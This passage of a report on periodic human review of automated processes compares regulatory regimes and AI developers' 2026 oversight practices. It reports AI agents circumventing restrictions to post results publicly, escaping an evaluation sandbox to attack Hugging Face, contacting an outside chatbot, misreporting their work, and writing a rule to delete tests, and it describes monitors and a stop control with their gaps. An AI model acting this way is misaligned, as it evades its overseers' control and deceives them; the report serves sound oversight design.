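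Only two of the nine rules in the table require testing the people who operate the process. In both cases the regulator made this a separate duty from reviewing the plant, with its own interval and records. None of the rules requires a single review that does both. A company that wants its periodic review to do both should keep the two sets of results separate, because good documentation of a process could otherwise hide the fact that two of its three engineers failed the prediction test.

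### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements on oversight. Article 14 requires companies to build each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system in operation, and to suspend it if it presents a serious risk.

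These articles correspond fairly well to the three abilities a periodic review tests, but they emphasize stopping a system more than changing it. Neither sets how often anyone must check that an overseer still has these abilities. A company could train its staff thoroughly at launch, record their names and set no date for testing them again. Article 14 also requires that a system can be stopped, which is a weaker guarantee than a recent test in which someone stopped it and timed how long that took.

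The EU has postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Patching ordinary business software isn't a listed use, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the company in the example.

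The White House Office of Management and Budget used the phrase "periodic human review" in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, on US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies were to test such systems in use and have people review them periodically, where feasible, for harm to performance, security, privacy and civil rights. They also had to train the systems' operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe.

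M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum with stricter review requirements. M-24-10 required a review at least every year and after any significant modification, with fresh testing in real conditions and consideration by someone not involved in the system's development or operation. M-25-21 gave agencies more freedom over timing. Since M-24-10 lasted only about a year, an agency should confirm which memorandum is in force before designing a review around either. The 2024 text is the better model for a review because it sets a maximum interval and also requires a review after significant changes.

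US bank supervisors have moved in the same direction. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to review each model at least once a year to see whether it worked as intended. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can bring about changes. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told community banks that it doesn't require annual validation and that the frequency should depend on risk. The 2011 text is therefore not a reliable guide to what supervisors expect today, but its challenger, who knows the subject and has influence, is a good description of the outsider in a periodic review.

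The pharmaceutical draft is more cautious. PharmTech (2025) reported that the proposed Annex 22 would require change control, performance monitoring and procedures for human review when needed, but that it doesn't cover generative AI or large language models, which manufacturers shouldn't use in critical applications. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described the annex as a draft in mid-November.

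All these rules assume that the regulated organisation can know and control what its system does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that agents weaken this assumption in two ways. An agent chooses its own means to a goal, so its actions can be hard to foresee. Knowledge of the agent's weaknesses is also scattered among the model's developer, the companies that adapt it and the organisation that uses it, often because each keeps its part confidential. They conclude that supervision after the event no longer works for managing risk, and that regulation should also cover the suppliers.

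The point about suppliers applies to the patch process. The engineers can read the instruction file and list every permission, but if the model's developer changes how the model interprets instructions, the engineers may have to infer the change from odd traces. A review can't give them information that only the developer has, but they can negotiate a contract that requires the developer to give notice of changes.

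The broader conclusion seems too strong when applied to periodic review. A review that comes too late to stop past patches can still reveal that nobody knows how to stop the next ones. Reed and colleagues, who had funding from Microsoft, make a legal argument and don't measure how well retrospective reviews work. Their argument is much stronger against relying on such reviews alone.

### Whether mandated reviews make anything safer

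Neither the IAEA guide nor the OSHA rule cites a measurement of how many accidents its reviews have prevented. This would be very hard to measure because the accidents that matter most are rare. If 100 plants without reviews would each have a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, the chance that none of them has one in a given decade is about 37%. If reviews halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 61%. A decade without a serious accident would therefore be weak evidence that the reviews had worked, and governments can't fairly compare plants by counting such accidents.

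There is better evidence for more frequent harms. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared employers that California's workplace safety agency chose at random for inspection with similar employers it didn't choose. The inspected employers had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Because the selection was random, this is convincing evidence that the inspections themselves helped. But the inspectors were government officials who were looking for hazards and could impose fines, so the result doesn't show that an internal review would have the same effect. It also doesn't show that anybody at the inspected workplaces understood them better afterwards.

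Who chooses the reviewer also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to select and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. For the patch process, this suggests that the head of engineering should appoint the outside reviewer, rather than let the three engineers invite a friend from another team, and that someone should occasionally repeat part of the reviewer's work.

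The drawbacks of periodic review are easier to see than the benefits. The IAEA draft allows up to three years for a complete review, nearly a third of the interval between reviews, although later reviews should normally take less time. The reviewers also set a cut-off date and ignore new information and changes to standards after it, so the final report is partly out of date. The draft acknowledges that some countries prefer to deal with safety issues as they arise, and that this spares the plant from having to carry out a large programme of corrections all at once.

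An annual certificate takes little effort to sign, and the signature doesn't prove that anybody compared the procedures with what people do. OSHA partly compensates by requiring employers to document a response to every audit finding and prove that they have corrected the deficiencies. Those records are harder to produce without doing the work, though producing them can still become a routine of marking findings as closed.

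The argument for testing operators every year comes from the experiments on pilots' skills, and no result here shows that such testing prevents accidents. Requiring the test on that basis is reasonable where a failure could be catastrophic. The same evidence wouldn't justify anything close to a reactor operator's training for a process that the company can switch off for a week without harm.

### What carries over to agents that change every week

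These review intervals are too long for a process that changes as often as the patch process. At the rate of change assumed earlier, the chance that all twelve steps would stay the same for a year is about 1 in 300,000, so a certificate that the process map is accurate would almost certainly be false long before the next one was due. Even a quarterly review would probably be out of date by the time it was finished if it took about four of the thirteen weeks, the same share of the interval that the first nuclear reviews may take.

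OSHA's control of changes transfers surprisingly well for a rule about steel tanks. At the same assumed rate, reviewing each change for an hour before it took effect would take a person about three hours a quarter, and only about 31 hours even at ten times that rate. The agents could write their proposed edits in a separate file, and an engineer would decide which ones to copy into the instructions. This would have stopped both the rule about deleting tests and the narrower billing rule on the day the agents wrote them.

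This control makes the agents learn more slowly from their mistakes, because useful edits have to wait for a person's approval. The company can limit the delay by requiring approval only for changes to the most important rules. In AI research, where changing the process may be the point of the work, the company would have to restrict what the agents can affect instead.

OSHA's exception for replacing a part with an equivalent one is dangerous when applied to language models, and it shouldn't cover a new version. A new valve is equivalent if it meets the design specification for pressure, size and material. A new version of a model may have the same name, price and interface, but no specification defines precisely how it will rate the risk of a patch or interpret an ambiguous rule.

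Several rules about people can be adopted almost unchanged:

- An engineer keeps the right to restart the process only while she has a recent drill on record, as a reactor operator keeps her licence by passing tests.
- After a long absence she works alongside a colleague first, and traces several cases from beginning to end in place of the plant tour.
- The instructions name the conditions that require an emergency stop.

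The simulator is harder to adapt to the patch process. A nuclear simulator is useful because the plant it imitates stays largely the same for years, and US rules require the simulator to resemble it closely. A practice copy of the patch process would need the same model version, instruction file, permissions and connections as the live one, and it could stop matching overnight. The engineers could rebuild the copy automatically from the live settings before each drill, and test stopping the live process wherever an interruption would do little harm.

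Trading rules are the best precedent for overseeing fast automated systems. Because these systems can cause serious losses before people have time to meet, the rules require a way to cancel orders immediately and a record of which algorithm was responsible for each order. The patch process should likewise record which agent, model version and rule produced each merge. If the engineers discover a bad rule, they can then find the patches released under it without rereading all 10,800.

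Where agents change too quickly for people to approve the important changes or keep a practice copy current, the alternative in the draft Annex 22 is to keep the agents out of critical work. The software company could let agents go on patching menus and help pages while people write every change to the screens that show a hospital patient's record.

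## What AI developers have said about reviewing their own automated work

The companies that build AI agents also use them on their own code and research, on a much larger scale than the patch process. Their 2026 publications about this use describe a lot of monitoring, some auditing, and a few reviews that resemble periodic review.

### Anthropic's figures and its employees' accounts

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic cautions that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues cite a similar statement from Alphabet that AI generates half of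 the new code at Google.

One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the patch process. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. An engineer who spent ten minutes reading each fix could get through 800 in about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. But a person who had spent four years on those errors would know that part of the system far better than one who had read the fixes.

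The post also quotes employees' comments from internal discussions. One employee had last written code about five months earlier. Another describes days when everything breaks for no reason they can see, and ends, "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore." These comments fit the pattern in which operators notice they have lost track only when something fails, but Anthropic chose them, so they don't show how common the experience is.

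Another comment is that small favours between colleagues, such as help with a script, used to create "a little mutual awareness", and Claude now makes them unnecessary. This matters for a team's shared understanding because an engineer who asks an agent how the patch process recognises duplicates gets her answer, but her colleague never learns that she didn't know.

Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the hardest tasks, and treats this as evidence that the code works. But staff would also correct Claude less if they had stopped checking its work closely. The company's success rate has the same problem, because a Claude model counts a session as successful only if it needed no corrections. That rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, on the most open-ended tasks. Much of the progress is probably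 real, because Claude also improved greatly on a speed test with fixed correctness checks, which don't depend on how closely people look.

As code arrives faster, Anthropic finds that human review has become a bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose review takes 20% of the time needed for a change, and agents do the other 80% ten times as fast. The whole job then goes only 3.6 times as fast, and review takes up 71% of the remaining time. Even if the agents finished instantly, the job could never go more than five times as fast. A manager who wants more speed will therefore look at review first.

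In a September 2026 post covered in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI warned that AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise it, and that people might lose practical control over its development.

### Checks on single changes and on whole sessions

An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Every check in use at the time had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some bugs that other checks miss. The result doesn't show what share of all bugs it catches or how many false alarms it raises.

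OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that checking one action at a time wasn't enough for agents that work for hours or days. It describes limited internal use of a model built for such work. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly on GitHub, where programmers share code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the public contest the model was working on had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

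OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session. Such a monitor can catch harmful combinations of steps, like the patch agents' two rules. It can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the session and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions. This can help an employee understand a session, but it isn't evidence that she has understood it.

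Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged those still missed low in severity. One was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end in its computing environment, and it failed only because it timed out. A periodic reviewer would also ask why the model had such broad permission and who had approved it.

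The replay is a sensible test of the monitor, but some of the improvement could be chance, because the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. The replay is also weaker evidence about unfamiliar failures, since OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to failures like these.

### How late OpenAI found out

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the agents had escaped the restrictions on an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report on the incident and Fortune's August coverage.

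OpenAI traced the attack a week after it ended and four days after the victim announced it. The patch agents would merge another 840 patches in a week.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring and set time limits for responding:

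1. Software inspects the model's internal activity and passes possible problems to more thorough automated investigators.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system brings up concerning activity.
3. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

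If the engineers could meet those limits for the patch process and stop it within a minute, a fault would let through about 5 bad patches instead of 38. But the first 30 minutes are counted only from when the software detects something, and the rule about deleting tests might never have started that count.

The fourth step is worth copying even in a small company, because it makes a pause the default when people are unsure.

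OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (November 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a monitor caught a model contacting an outside chatbot during training in September.

### What the pauses cost, and how OpenAI stops a job

OpenAI has stopped important work several times in 2026.

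| What stopped | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to the model for long tasks | It got around restrictions | Not published |
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack | Different for each workload |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release | The attack, and the expected abilities of the next model | Two weeks |
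| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | The September incident | 11 days |

OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* gives the restart date in the fourth row, and *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the length of the last pause. According to The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

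OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money they had cost. OpenAI's pauses show that a company under strong commercial pressure can stop valuable work for weeks. They are weaker evidence about how quickly it could stop in an emergency. OpenAI began each pause after something had gone wrong.

OpenAI restarted slowly after the July attack. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately. Many workloads involving its next model, Astra, were still on hold in mid-August. The company moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

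In November, OpenAI announced a stop control called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, the job can no longer get output. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

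This design doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often, or on the model's cooperation. However, CIOL points out that the program behind a job may keep running after it loses access to the model. It might then finish an action the model had already prepared. The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to intervene. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, and it hasn't disclosed how often it has used the control or how many of those stops were false alarms.

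A reviewer should also check for a circular dependency, in case engineers rely on AI agents to repair Control Room and those agents' requests pass through it.

### Reviews before the next stage, and METR's outside review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before outside customers get it. An internal advisory group may review the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A move to a new stage triggers this safety review, much as certain events bring a periodic review forward. An agent that did the same internal job for a year would need a scheduled review as well.

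OpenAI is also introducing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines of 29 September call for manual checks of training data, agent transcripts that nobody can alter, and alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that following the guidelines in full would be far better than current practice, but isn't sure it would be enough.

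Raj reports that, by November, every OpenAI research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case. Like any other authorisation, a safety case needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it early.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers its models might pose. The February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research and development. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material from Anthropic.

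METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted from its earlier research that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

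METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An internal reviewer who already believed the conclusion could easily have accepted the argument.

A small team could easily repeat the mistake about the missing answer. Suppose two of the three engineers report that they could fix bugs without the agents, and the third leaves the question blank. The record should show two answers and one missing. Better still, the outsider could give each engineer a bug to fix without the agents.

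| Practice | Closest to | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated review of proposed changes | Approval of single actions | Each change |
| Anthropic: check of the reviewer against past bugs | Error audit | A decision to test the reviewer |
| OpenAI: monitor that follows whole sessions | Continuous monitoring | It runs during the session |
| OpenAI: replay of earlier cases | A test of the monitor | Restoring access after a pause |
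| OpenAI: safety review before each stage | Periodic review, but without a set interval | A model's move to the next stage |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, with METR's review | Periodic review of the risk, with an outside reviewer | A new report |

None of these practices tests whether employees can explain, predict or change the automated work they are responsible for. The companies might test this in training or in exercises they haven't published, but outsiders can't tell.

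Anthropic has built something close to the necessary test, but used it on its models. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestions above the researcher's own choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The company could use the same records to give a prediction test to the people responsible for its agents.

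### Measuring oversight

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Several concern oversight and would suit other automated processes.

| Metric | What the company records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospectives on oversight | Defects in AI-generated work, how severe they were, when people found them and what review the work had received | People never find some defects |
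| Time allocation | How researchers divide their time between activities, including reviewing AI output | Time doesn't measure attention |
| Permission lists | What agents may do, and what approval each action needs | Practice may differ from the list |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How AI influenced decisions such as whether to start a training run | Researchers may understate its role |
| Tests with deliberate sabotage | The share of sabotage attempts that the company's oversight catches | Shows nothing about how often agents would attempt sabotage unprompted |

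The retrospectives come closest to measuring whether oversight works. In them, a company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes, experiment analyses and logs of how agents monitored a training run. It would then compare defect rates and the time people take to find defects at different levels of review.

That comparison can mislead because the agents send people the riskier patches. If 1% of the automatically merged patches turned out to be faulty, but 3% of those that a person approved, human review could seem to make patches worse even if it didn't. For a fair comparison, the engineers would have to choose some low-risk patches at random for human review and compare them with low-risk patches that nobody reviewed.

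They would need a lot of patches. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If review halved the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, each group would need about 4,700 patches. Reviewing one group at ten minutes a patch would take about 780 hours, half of the three engineers' working time for a quarter.

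The time people take to find a defect is also easy to misread. Any defect already found in last week's patches was found within about a week, because defects that take longer to find haven't been found yet. A company that compares these times with those for last spring's patches will think its reviewers have become much faster. It should count only defects found within the same period after each merge, such as 30 days.

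Chan and colleagues rate the retrospectives as the most laborious way for companies to track oversight, and recommend starting with permission lists, time allocation and high-stakes decisions. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, which would make it hard to verify, and some of it could reveal commercial secrets or weaknesses. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and that independent organisations check the results.

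Automation could also make oversight easier, according to the same paper. Agents leave fuller records than people do, a company can monitor them continuously in a way employees wouldn't accept, and researchers who no longer do routine work have more time to check it. But the paper warns that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code they need to spot errors.

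None of the 14 metrics measures that knowledge directly, although the paper's definition of oversight includes understanding. A company could add a fifteenth metric by recording its operators' scores on the prediction test.

### Asking agents to call for a person

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in its training, asks Claude to place a high value on people's ability to understand and correct its actions. Claude should not undermine that ability even when it is confident in its own reasoning, and should not resist if somebody with proper authority orders it to stop an action. This helps only when somebody gives the order, and nobody may be watching a process that runs well. A company might hope that the agents themselves will bring people back to such a process.

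The constitution also asks Claude to disclose any way it falls short on a task instead of quietly delivering worse work. A patch agent that followed this would report a test it couldn't get to pass. But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. The patch engineers would have to strike the same balance, because frequent requests lead to careless approvals.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not match the document. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its release in September after tests showed that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes.

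The patch engineers therefore still need an automatic alert for edits to the rules on testing and risk. The agents could add a note to the alert that explains the change and lists the patches it would affect. To test whether the agents also ask for help when they should, the outsider could submit a harmless bug report that the low-risk rule doesn't clearly cover, then see whether the agents ask an engineer or decide for themselves.
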